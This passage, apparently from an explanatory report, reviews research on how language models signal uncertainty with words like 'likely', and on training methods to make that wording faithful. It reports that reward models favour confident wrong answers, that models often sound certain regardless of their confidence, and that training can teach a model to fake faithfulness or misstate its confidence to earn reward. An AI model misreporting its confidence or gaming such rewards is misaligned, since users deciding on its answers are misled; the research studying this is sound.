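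The remaining choice is how wide the range should be. For the engineer's second pump, "66–90% certain (likely)" is clear but leaves her undecided, because her 80% threshold lies inside it. If the system said "78%", she would open the pump. It should give her the narrower figure only if its estimates are good enough to tell 78% from 82%. Otherwise it should give the wide range, and she has to decide knowing that the estimate can't settle the question.

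## Does a model mean by "likely" what its reader hears?

A writer can use a lexicon built from readers' usage to choose a word for a 75% chance. Language models learn uncertainty words by predicting human text, and later training rewards the answers that people like best. This training doesn't guarantee that a model uses "likely" for the same odds as people do. The engineer's log can correct a mismatch only if the mismatch stays constant, so it matters whether models use these words as people do and, if not, whether each model at least uses them consistently.

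### How models read the words

A model both reads "likely" in other people's sentences and writes it in its own answers. Reading is easier to test, because researchers can ask the model to put a number on the word, as psychologists do with people. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024, later published in npj Complexity), Tang, Shen and Kejriwal put 17 terms into short narratives. They collected 15 estimates of each term from GPT-3.5 and from GPT-4, among other models, and compared them with answers from 123 people in a social media survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider.

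GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the 17 terms and GPT-4 on 12. Both models agreed with people on "about even", and GPT-4 also did on "almost certain" and "highly likely". GPT-4's median answer was 15 points from the human median for "likely" and 10 points from it for "probable", "unlikely", "little chance" and "we doubt". Although GPT-4 was the more capable model, GPT-3.5 came closer to people in most comparisons.

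The number of significant differences makes the gap look wider than it is. Fifteen answers from one model tend to cluster, so they can differ significantly from the human answers even when they are only slightly off the human median and many people gave the same answer. GPT-3.5's gap on "probable" is only five points, yet it is one of the 11 significant differences. GPT-4's gap on "likely" is harder to dismiss because its median is 15 points from the human median, well outside the 65% to 75% range where half the people surveyed put the word.

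Switching the prompts from English to Chinese moved some terms much further. "Highly likely" shifted by 10 points for both GPT models, and "we doubt" by 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 for GPT-3.5. Translation may explain much of the shift in "we doubt", because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". ERNIE-4, a model trained mainly on Chinese text, differed significantly from the English-speaking sample on 12 terms. In a translated report, a term may therefore stand for a different probability than in the original, even if the same model wrote both versions.

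A newer model did better in a later test. Liu and Cohan wanted to automate judgments of how decisive a sentence sounds, so they had Gemini-2.0-Flash score 110 sentences for each of 16 phrases from the same survey. Its average score for each phrase was within 0.08 of the median human reading, and for "likely" it was 0.71, against 0.70 for people. On 800 texts that were more varied, its scores had a correlation of only 0.68 with people's decisiveness ratings. Liu and Cohan had chosen it as the best of eight candidates, and GPT-5's correlation was 0.55. At least one model can therefore interpret common phrases about as people do on average, but it matches people less closely on whole passages.

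### What the words are worth when a model writes them

Choosing the right word is a different skill, and GPT-4 was worse at it. Tang and colleagues gave it 20 measurements and asked it to complete a sentence about the next one with "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not". In one question, 12 of 20 specimens were shorter than 99, and the model had to choose a word for the chance that another would be too. It beat random guessing on all four of the study's measures of consistency, but it often kept the same word as the odds rose from question to question. It therefore scored high on a measure that only penalizes changing the word in the wrong direction, and much lower on a stricter one that also penalizes using the same word for everything.

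When a model answers from memory, nobody knows the correct odds in advance, so researchers have to check how often its answers are right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built two tables in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. One lists 115 uncertainty markers with the probabilities that people attach to them, taken from psychology papers published between 1967 and 2022. The other gives values for the same kind of marker as one particular model uses it. An algorithm called VOCAL fits these values to the model's record of right and wrong answers.

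The prompt lists the human markers and tells the model to work some of them into its reply. VOCAL assigns each marker a value between 0 and 1 and scores a reply by the average of its markers' values, ĉ. It then adjusts the values to make this loss as small as possible over a set of training answers:

$$-z\log \hat{c}-(1-z)\log(1-\hat{c})$$

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the loss is large when a wrong answer has a high score or a right answer has a low one. If a marker is the only one in n answers, and k of those answers are right, the total loss is smallest when the marker's value is k/n. For example, if "likely" is the only marker in 20 answers and 14 are right, its value is 0.7, the same value the engineer would get from the log.

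A second term in the loss pulls similar markers towards similar values, so that a rare marker's value doesn't depend too heavily on a couple of answers. VOCAL measures similarity by the short strings that two markers share. If these are strings of letters, they are a poor guide to meaning, because "likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct three-letter strings.

Some of the values for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, look alarming beside the human ones:

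| Marker | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

These values may be positions in a ranking, though Duan and colleagues read them as probabilities and conclude that GPT-4o is out of line with human usage. Every value in the full GPT-4o table is, to three decimals, a whole multiple of 1/31, and eight markers, including "very likely", "because" and "can", share the value 11/31. GPT-3.5's values on the same questions are all multiples of 1/25. Positions in a ranking would all be multiples of one fraction, but success rates for words that occur different numbers of times would be very unlikely to be. If the values are rankings, the last row shows only that "likely" came last among GPT-4o's markers, not that GPT-4o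 was wrong every time it used the word.

Even the ranking has weak support. The default training set has 300 questions per dataset, and Duan and colleagues warn that the values of rare markers are unstable. Words such as "because" and "can" also don't usually express doubt.

This problem doesn't affect the study's other main result, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Scored with the human table, GPT-4o's phrases did worse than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The AUROC was 0.41, meaning its more confident phrases went slightly more often with errors. The fitted table raised the AUROC to about 0.6 and also beat the human table on other datasets. VOCAL did better in five of six comparisons with two methods that use the probabilities a model assigns to its own text. So the model's wording holds some information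 that readers will miss or get backwards if they take the words in their ordinary sense.

The fitted values also vary by subject. For GPT-3.5, the value for "not completely confident" is 0.76 on the science questions and 0.003 on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Small samples could explain much of that difference, so we can't tell from Duan and colleagues' tables whether a model's scale is constant across subjects.

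### Readers judge more than the marker

A model whose "likely" matched the human average could still leave readers with the wrong belief, because they respond to the whole reply. The experiments by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, described earlier, measured this as two gaps between readers and the model. The calibration gap is the difference in their confidence in an answer, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers trusted the answers too much, and longer explanations increased that trust.

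Suppose an assistant tells two engineers that a bearing is "likely" sound, and gives one of them a single sentence of reasons and the other three paragraphs about vibration readings. The engineer with the longer reply will probably be more confident that the bearing is sound, even though both were told "likely". An official probability range for "likely" would do little about this, because it wouldn't address the effect of the longer explanation.

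The effect also makes it harder to learn what a model means by words like "likely". If a model tends to write more about topics it has more information on, a reader's impression of "likely" will partly reflect the length of the replies that contained it. A written log of outcomes avoids this problem because it records whether the bearing was sound, regardless of how persuasive the reply was.

### Measuring a model's own scale

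Liu and Cohan tested whether a model uses words like "likely" consistently, on a scale of its own. They measured marker internal confidence (MIC), the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences in which a model uses a given marker on a given set of questions. They tested 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets covering general knowledge, science, language puzzles and the detection of false statements.

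The researchers first asked the model each question and told it to hedge precisely, using at most one marker per sentence. Software split the replies into sentences, and a second model extracted the markers and merged variants such as "possible" and "possibly". The researchers discarded sentences with more than one marker, kept only markers that occurred at least ten times, and treated the absence of a marker as a marker too.

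They then estimated each sentence's intrinsic confidence by the method described earlier, with 20 further replies and another model as the judge. The one refinement is that a reply which neither supports nor contradicts the sentence counts as half a contradiction. MIC is the average over all S sentences that contain the marker E:

$$\mathrm{MIC}_E=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\text{containing}\,E}\mathrm{conf}(s)$$

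Suppose a model writes "likely" in three sentences about pumps. Of the 20 further replies, two contradict the first sentence and 18 support it, so its confidence is 0.9. Four contradict the second sentence and four don't address it. Replies that don't address a sentence count half, so the second sentence's confidence is 1 − (4 + 2)/20 = 0.7. Ten contradict the third, so its confidence is 0.5. The MIC of "likely" on pumps is the average of the three, 0.7.

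If the model has its own scale, "likely" should mean about 0.7 on other subjects too, and clearly more than words such as "possibly". A model could meet both conditions and still use these words differently from people.

The method depends on automatic judges, which the researchers checked by hand on 300 samples. The judge that detects contradictions agreed with human annotators 98% of the time. They found the extraction of markers nearly as accurate, though one of their own examples is doubtful. GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans are "often" more hostile to algae, and the software counted "often" as a hedge, even though the word describes the oceans rather than the model's doubt.

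### The same word on different subjects

The figures for Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, show how the scale behaves. PopQA asks about people and works that are often obscure, SimpleQA has short questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, HaluEval includes questions about whether a given response is made up, MMLU covers 57 subjects, and SciQ is the set of science questions described above.

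| Marker | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Presumably | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Apparently | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Intrinsic confidence usually varies more with the subject than with the hedging word. Qwen's is 0.86 when it uses "possibly" about science, but 0.66 when it uses "probably" about people and works. On SimpleQA, confidence is higher for "might" than for "probably". Within a single subject, confidence usually differs little across the six words, with a range of 0.16 on PopQA and 0.13 on SciQ. The exception is HaluEval, where confidence falls to 0.24 for "possibly".

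To compare all 13 models, Liu and Cohan calculated the MICs on one part of a dataset and measured how much the confidence of individual sentences in another part differed from those MICs. They repeated this with MICs from a different dataset. They also measured the spread of the MICs within a dataset (their standard deviation divided by their average) and how closely the rankings of markers on different datasets agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

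| Model | Error within a task | Error across tasks | Spread | Ranking agreement | Ranking agreement, hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
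| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Range, all 13 models | 0.08–0.16 | 0.12–0.29 | 0.08–0.29 | 0.32–0.90 | 0.03–0.80 |

Every model's error is larger across tasks than within one task, and GPT-5's more than doubles. Someone who had learned exactly what GPT-5's markers meant on one dataset would be off by an average of 26 points when applying that knowledge to another.

A model can also have a low error because its markers all stand for nearly the same confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest errors in the table and ties with Gemini 3 Flash for the narrowest spread. If its markers average 0.9, a spread of 0.08 means a standard deviation of about 0.07, so most markers are close to that average. Any prediction near 0.9 would then be right to within a few points, whatever word the model had used. Liu and Cohan found that larger models were more stable but that their markers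 were also less distinct from one another, so the stability doesn't show that large models have mastered the vocabulary.

Most models distinguish hedging from not hedging fairly reliably but distinguish one hedge from another poorly. Ranking agreement, which measures how consistently a model's stronger words stay stronger than its weaker ones wherever it uses them, has a median of 0.77 across the 13 models. Much of this comes from unhedged sentences, which usually rank highest. When Liu and Cohan removed them, agreement fell for 11 of the 13 models, and the median dropped to 0.39. Plots of the MICs do show several separate clusters in the larger models, so there may be a few coarse grades within the hedged sentences.

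Difficulty probably explains a good part of the drift. For seven of the 13 models, the correlation between a marker's MIC and the model's accuracy on the dataset was above 0.6, so the same word tends to signal more confidence on datasets those models find easier. The instruction to hedge may also contribute. A model that is nearly certain of every science answer will still hedge some of them if told to, and will then use "likely" for answers it would give 19 times in 20.

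When Liu and Cohan reran the analysis on five models with only the markers that occurred 100 times or more, the results barely changed, so rare words don't explain the findings for those models. But the tests leave out long answers and extended reasoning, since the researchers limited most replies to 256 tokens (a few hundred words at most) and switched off the models' step-by-step thinking where they could.

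### When accuracy is the yardstick

MIC doesn't measure whether the answers are right. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, defined a marker's confidence as the share of answers containing it that are right. They tested seven models on seven datasets, including ones on law, medicine and school maths, and used these rates to predict accuracy on new questions.

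On new questions from the same dataset, the rates were out by 8.2 percentage points on average. On questions from a different dataset, they were out by 17.7. When the researchers asked the same models to state a percentage, the stated percentages were out by 16.6. Markers with rates learned on the same dataset were more accurate than the stated percentages in six of the seven models. Markers with rates from another dataset were less accurate than the stated percentages, also in six of seven. GPT-4o was the exception to the first pattern, with stated percentages out by 7.6 points and markers out by 8.6.

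The spread was again narrow. Only four of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a marker that was used at least ten times and whose answers were right less than 10% of the time, so the models had hardly any phrase that reliably signaled a wrong answer. The agreement between rankings averaged 0.21, lower than in Liu and Cohan's study even after they removed unhedged sentences. The two figures come from different models and datasets and measure different things, so their difference shouldn't be given much weight. Both studies found the same direction of change from familiar to unfamiliar questions.

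They also agree that a marker's success rate varies less across datasets in stronger models. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.88 between a model's accuracy and this variation. That figure comes from only seven models, and the most accurate ones have less room to vary, because a rate that is always above 80% can't move by more than 20 points. It is therefore hard to say whether better models have learned to use the words consistently or are just right more often on every dataset.

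*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) tested 80 models and found that confidence read from the wording of an answer was better calibrated than stated numbers or token probabilities, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wording can be the better measure on average and still change its meaning from one subject to the next, and Liu and colleagues' figures show both. The 2025 study also found better uncertainty estimates on reasoning tasks than on knowledge-heavy ones, which suggests that a user's experience with one kind of task is a poor guide to the other.

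### Scoring wording against intrinsic confidence

MIC ignores what readers make of a word. The faithfulness score brings them back in. It compares each sentence's intrinsic confidence with its decisiveness, which is how sure the sentence sounds to people on a scale from 0 to 1, as estimated by a judge such as the one that scored "likely" at 0.71. For a reply of L sentences:

$$F=1-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(s_l)-\mathrm{conf}(s_l)\bigr|$$

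Suppose an assistant writes that a shaft is steel and that the bearing is probably sound. The first claim has a decisiveness of 1 and an intrinsic confidence of 0.9, and the second has values of 0.7 and 0.4. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2, so the reply scores 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. A gap lowers the score by the same amount whether the wording is too confident or not confident enough.

Averaging this score over a whole dataset would flatter a model that faces easy questions. Take a model that states everything flatly, with 90 of its 100 answers at an intrinsic confidence of 0.95 and ten at 0.15. Its simple average is 0.87, although it sounds certain about ten answers that it would mostly contradict if someone asked again. The conditional measure, cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation), gives equal weight to each level of confidence:

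$$\mathrm{cMFG}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim U[0,1]}\bigl[F \mid \mathrm{conf}=c\bigr]$$

In practice, researchers leave out questions that the model declined to answer, sort the remaining answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the bins' scores. In the example, only two bins contain answers, and the average of their two scores is 0.55.

Liu and Cohan's baseline of 0.5 for wording unrelated to confidence is correct for a model that always sounds certain. Such a model's score at each level of confidence equals the confidence itself, which averages 0.5 across all levels from 0 to 1. But a model that described every answer as "about even", with a decisiveness of 0.5, would be off by only 0.25 on average and would score 0.75. Its wording would be as useless to a reader as constant certainty, so a cMFG of 0.7 isn't evidence that a model's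 wording follows its confidence. Showing that would require comparing the model's score with that of the best constant phrase.

Yona and colleagues still describe faithful wording as an unsolved problem in 2026 and report that models typically sound confident whatever their intrinsic uncertainty. The Qwen figures show that hedged sentences can instead understate a model's confidence. People read "likely" as about 0.7, but on the science questions Qwen's sentences with that word have an average confidence of 0.96, so their average faithfulness can't be much above 0.75. On PopQA, where sentences with "likely" have an average confidence of 0.63, average faithfulness could reach about 0.92. Across models, Liu and Cohan found that the markers associated with the highest intrinsic confidence were the main source of unfaithful sentences.

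Yona and colleagues propose that "I am confident" should mean the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. They argue that this is an easier target than truth, because the model only has to report on its own behaviour. They also warn that training could teach a model to fake this. It might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare, which would look faithful on a test full of rare names but fail elsewhere. The warning applies to everything in this section, so methods that raise faithfulness have to guard against the problem and users have to allow for it.

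### What a user can learn of a model's vocabulary

The results favour keeping one log for each kind of task over one for each word. Qwen's six hedges on PopQA average 0.58, and none of them is more than 0.08 from that. The word "likely" averages 0.75 over the five datasets in the table, but it is about 0.2 away from that on two of them. These figures measure intrinsic confidence, whereas an engineer's log would record right and wrong answers. But Liu and colleagues' results for accuracy also favour logging by task, with an average error of 8 points on familiar questions and 18 on unfamiliar ones.

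The difference can change what she should do. Suppose the assistant has been right 70% of the time when it said "probably" about bearings, and she must check a pump unless the chance that it is sound is above 60%. If the 70% is off by at most 8 points for the next bearing, the true figure is at least 62%, and she is right to leave the pump running. If she applies the same 70% to seals on a similar pump, the error could be 18 points and the true figure 52%, in which case she should open the pump.

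A separate log for each word in each kind of task would take a long time to fill. To estimate a 70% success rate to within ten points, she needs about 80 cases, so six words and five kinds of task would need 2,400. If her assistant hedged in only 7.5% of responses, as ChatGPT did in the Columbia Journalism Review's test, she would have to ask more than a thousand questions to collect 80 hedged answers of any kind. The studies with many markers got them by instructing the model to hedge, which may change what the hedges mean. Duan and colleagues' algorithm was also short of data. With 100 training examples, its fitted values separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.52), and with 500 they reached 0.60.

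Within a task, the most useful distinction to learn is between hedged and unhedged answers, since it accounts for most of the consistency that Liu and Cohan found. But on the science questions, GPT-5's sentences with "most likely" had a higher average confidence (0.81) than its unhedged sentences (0.74), so an engineer who checked only the hedged answers would have skipped the group with lower average confidence. Her log should therefore include unhedged answers too, and she should check some of them however sure they sound.

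After a change of model, an old log may still help show which of the new model's answers to check first, because models seem to share some of their habits. When Duan and colleagues fitted a table of markers to one model's answers on SciQ and used it to sort another model's answers, AUROC stayed between 0.60 and 0.72. But to put a percentage on the new model's answers, she needs new cases from that model, on her own kind of task.

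## How can a model be made to signal its uncertainty more clearly?

A developer who wants an assistant to write "likely" at the right moments has to decide whether the word should match how often the model's answers are right, the model's intrinsic confidence, or what a reader will conclude. These can differ enough to change a decision, and researchers have built training methods around each.

### What should a signal match?

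Suppose the assistant judges the bearing in the engineer's first pump to be sound and repeats that judgement in 18 of 20 further replies. Its intrinsic confidence is then 0.9, but only 55% of bearings with these readings are sound. Leaving the pump running would lose 4.5 hours on average and opening it takes four, so she should open it.

An operator will leave a pump running if she thinks it is more than 60% likely to be sound. An assistant that matches its wording to its intrinsic confidence will write "very likely sound", and she will leave the pump running. An assistant that matches its wording to its accuracy, which supports an estimate of 55%, will write "slightly more likely sound than not". She may still leave the pump running, because longer explanations make readers more confident, and three paragraphs about vibration readings could raise her estimate to 65%. An assistant that chooses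 its wording by the estimate she will form will shorten the explanation or weaken the phrase until she arrives at 55%, and she will open the pump.

Accuracy is the most obvious thing to match the model's wording to, because the engineer's decision depends on whether the model is right about the bearing, not on how consistent it is. But a developer can only do this with a set of questions that have known answers and resemble hers. Such sets exist for exam questions but rarely for questions about pumps.

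A developer can estimate a model's intrinsic confidence without an answer key by sampling its answers to a question and checking how consistent they are. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *MetaFaith* that leading calibration methods, which tune confidence towards accuracy, did little to match a model's wording to its intrinsic confidence and sometimes worsened the match. However, a model can be consistently wrong, so wording that matches its intrinsic confidence can still express confidence in a false answer.

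Decision theory gives a reason to judge a model's text by the forecasts readers make from it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated for a given reader if that reader makes calibrated forecasts after reading its text. Someone with calibrated forecasts can estimate the expected loss of each option as accurately, on average, as if she knew the true odds, so she does best by choosing the option with the lowest expected loss. This guarantee holds in full only for a strict form of calibration, which covers the probabilities of all possible answers, and looser forms give weaker guarantees. It also applies only to that reader, since the same text may lead an engineer to forecast 55% and an apprentice to forecast 70%.

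A developer who focuses on how confident the reader ends up must still decide what that confidence should match. Band and colleagues use the truth, but a developer could instead use the model's intrinsic confidence. Developers therefore have to choose both which number to convey and whether to check it in the text or in what the reader comes to believe.

### What preference training rewards

Most chatbots learn their style of reply from human preferences. People compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The chatbot is then trained to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing replies prefer confident prose, the chatbot will learn to write it.

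*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down replies that admit uncertainty and often prefer a confident reply that is slightly wrong to a hedged one that is accurate, but it offers no experiment of its own. Better evidence comes from *One Bias After Another* (2026), which tested reward models on answers with the same content, stated either directly or with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". When the answer was wrong, every reward model scored the direct version significantly higher. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

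If training penalises every hedge equally, a model learns to drop hedges from doubtful answers as well as confident ones. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and a hedge loses a tenth of a point either way. A model that is 90% sure expects 0.9 points without the hedge and 0.8 with it, and a model that is 30% sure expects 0.3 and 0.2. To keep hedges on doubtful answers, the reward has to favour them when the answer is wrong. If a hedge instead loses 0.1 points on a right answer and gains 0.3 on a wrong one, it raises the expected score whenever the model's chance of being right is below 75%.

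These results concern reward models, and a finished chatbot also reflects other training. The bias also seems correctable. The researchers found a direction in the reward models' internal representations that corresponds to hedging, and adjusting the models along it reduced the bias in every model they tested. People don't always dislike hedges, either. In the MetaFaith study, human judges preferred its more carefully hedged replies 83% of the time over those from a simple instruction to express uncertainty. Raters may be more likely to reward hedging when they are thinking about uncertainty than when they are asked only which reply is better.

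### What developers ask of their models

The leading developers say they want their models to express uncertainty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" among the Spec's guidelines, which are defaults that users and developers can override. Asking clarifying questions is also a guideline.

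The first version of the Spec, from May 2024, also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The reward models in *One Bias After Another* reversed the last two. A developer could therefore publish the ranking, train on ordinary preference data, and get a chatbot that favors confident wrong answers over hedged ones.

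As a rule of thumb, the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tell the assistant to mention uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does. For the first pump, the assistant need not mention a drop from 95% to 85%, but it must mention a drop from 70% to 55%, which crosses the engineer's 60% threshold. The rule is sensible, but the assistant can follow it only if it knows that threshold, and the engineer may never have told it. The October edition also acknowledges that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

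Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. Neither the constitution nor OpenAI's corresponding document for ChatGPT assigns probabilities to particular words, so an operator can't look up what "likely" means in ChatGPT or Claude as she could in ICD 203, the US intelligence directive on analytic standards.

### Better instructions

The easiest way to change a model's wording is to ask. MetaFaith does this with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. It uses a master prompt to have one language model write instructions for another. These instructions tell the second model to reflect on how sure it is, a form of metacognition, and to express that in its answer. The method needs no training and no access to the model's internal workings, so anyone who can give a model instructions can use it.

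MetaFaith tested 16 models on 10 datasets and found that, without special instructions, their wording poorly matched their intrinsic confidence. A generic request to express uncertainty helped only slightly. The study also tried 12 prompting strategies that were more elaborate, such as showing the model worked examples, and these helped but not enough. MetaFaith's own prompts raised the faithfulness score, which measures how well wording matches confidence, by up to 61% across 14 models, and a single prompt worked on all the datasets.

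A prompt can only elicit uncertainty that the model can already report. It also competes with the model's other tasks, and in a later test, reported below, the model's answers became slightly less accurate.

### Paying a model for its reader's forecasts

Band and colleagues introduced the idea of rewarding a model based on what its reader then predicts. They used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. They wanted the model to write whole paragraphs with confidence statements throughout, so they had another model turn each question into a request for a paragraph on its subject.

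In the first stage, the researchers trained the model to express its uncertainty. They sampled many paragraphs for the same request and had a stronger model merge them into one, with a confidence for each claim based on how many of the paragraphs included it. If 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the merged paragraph gives those odds. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on the merged paragraphs, after which its statements reflected its intrinsic confidence.

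The second stage pulls the statements towards the truth. A simulated reader sees the paragraph z and the original question x, and spreads probability over possible answers. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader f gave to the right answer y:

$$R = \log f(x,z)_y$$

A model can be rewarded with the logarithm of the probability that a reader of its text gives to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the model does best on average when the reader's forecast equals the true odds. Suppose 70% of bearings with certain readings are sound. Text that leaves the reader 70% confident that such a bearing is sound earns an average of 0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3, or −0.61. Text that leaves her at 95% earns −0.93, because the penalty is large in the 30% of cases where the bearing is faulty, and text that leaves her at 50% earns −0.69. Both overstatement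 and needless doubt therefore lower the reward. In principle, the reward also depends on anything else in the text that sways the reader, such as a long and persuasive explanation.

Asking people for forecasts throughout training would have cost too much, so two small models simulated the reader. One listed the answers that the paragraph offered, and the other gave each a probability. Training penalized probabilities that didn't add up to one. It also penalized Llama for drifting too far from its first-stage version, which limited its chances to exploit quirks of the simulated reader.

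Readers' forecasts had a clearly lower ECE with the trained model than with a version trained only to be factually correct, and the trained model was at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia, and for simulated readers on trivia, quiz-show, science and biomedical questions. The forecasts covered a wide range of probabilities, so the low ECE did not come from giving every answer the same middling confidence. The model's ECE was comparable to that of GPT-4 methods, although GPT-4 got far more answers right.

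The researchers also asked for short biographies of 500 people, a task the model had not trained on. The model gave 75% confidence that Rory Byrne, the Formula One designer, had been chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African. The stated uncertainty gives readers reason not to rely on either birthplace, but it also implies that one of them is right. Across all the biographies, calibration and accuracy both improved. Some of the gain in accuracy came from vaguer claims, which are easier to get right, so readers may be getting more reliable claims but less detail.

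The human readers were told to ignore what they already knew about the answer. That isolates the effect of the text, but an engineer should not ignore what she knows about her pumps, and her forecast will combine that knowledge with the text. The result also comes from one small 2023 model, and another model reading "I estimate with 75% confidence" may use it more easily than a tired person would.

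### Training a model to report its own consistency

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used intrinsic confidence as the target. They worked mainly with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They first taught each model the format by fine-tuning it on 1,800 of its own answers, with the intrinsic confidence written after every sentence.

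The main training used 2,000 questions from PopQA. The model had previously rated how well its wording on each question matched its confidence, and the researchers took the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. For every question it wrote 32 answers and put a number from 0 to 1 after each sentence. A second model checked how far the answers agreed, which gave the intrinsic confidence g of each sentence. The main reward compares g with the stated number c over the N sentences of an answer:

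$$r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-(c_i-g_i)^2\bigr)$$

This reward has a weight of 12. The rewards for getting the answer right and for matching the stated confidence to whether it is right each have a weight of 1. The remaining rewards are for keeping to the format.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens each answer according to how far its reward exceeds the average of its group. The new element adjusts this by asking the model, after each answer, how confident it is that its stated numbers match its true confidence. The researchers compare this prediction with the actual share of sentences whose number was within 0.1 of the intrinsic confidence:

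$$Z = 1-(F_{\text{predicted}}-F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

If an answer is more faithful than its group's average, the faithfulness part of its learning signal is multiplied by 1 + Z. Suppose three of an answer's four sentences have numbers within 0.1, so the actual share is 0.75. If the model predicted 0.95, Z is 0.96 and the multiplier is 1.96. If it predicted 0.25, Z is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.75. The more accurate prediction makes the signal 12% stronger, a fairly small difference.

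The restriction to answers that are already faithful is there because, when the researchers rewarded accurate self-judgement directly, a model could earn the reward by misstating its confidence and correctly predicting that it had done so.

The table gives the average faithfulness score and accuracy over ten datasets. The score refines cMFG by sorting answers into equally large groups, so that no group is empty, and weighting each group by the range of confidence it covers. The hedging templates in the third row come from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, which fine-tunes a model on answers with hedges in fixed sentence patterns.

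| Method | Llama: faithfulness | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: faithfulness | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning on hedging templates | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| With feedback, numbers rewritten as words | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

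Repeating one well-chosen phrase in every one-sentence answer would score 0.75 or more. The first three rows score lower than that, and so do Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61), even with a metacognitive prompt. Metacognitive feedback exceeds that baseline by eight or nine points, and plots of stated against intrinsic confidence show the two rising together over the whole range. The MetaFaith row is harder to interpret because the paper's appendix lists the same system prompt for the unmodified models.

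Liu and colleagues report that the feedback improves on standard reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That was the gain for Qwen, which ended below the unmodified model with reinforcement learning alone; the gain for Llama was 9%. The preliminary fine-tuning included 200 questions from each of the ten datasets, which qualifies the claim that training on one carries over to the other nine. Without that fine-tuning, Llama still averaged about 0.8, but Qwen fell to about 0.69. With it, results were nearly the same whether the main training used PopQA, questions with no answer, made-up responses or school maths.

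These small models now report their consistency better than GPT-5 does, but they are right far less often, with Llama at 41% and GPT-5 at 69%. Adding the feedback also made Llama's intrinsic confidence a worse guide to whether it was right. The average squared gap between the two was 0.20 after reinforcement learning alone and 0.26 with the feedback. If the model calls the bearing sound in 18 of 20 replies, a perfect result of this training would still be for it to report 0.9, whether or not the bearing is sound.

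### Turning a number into a phrase

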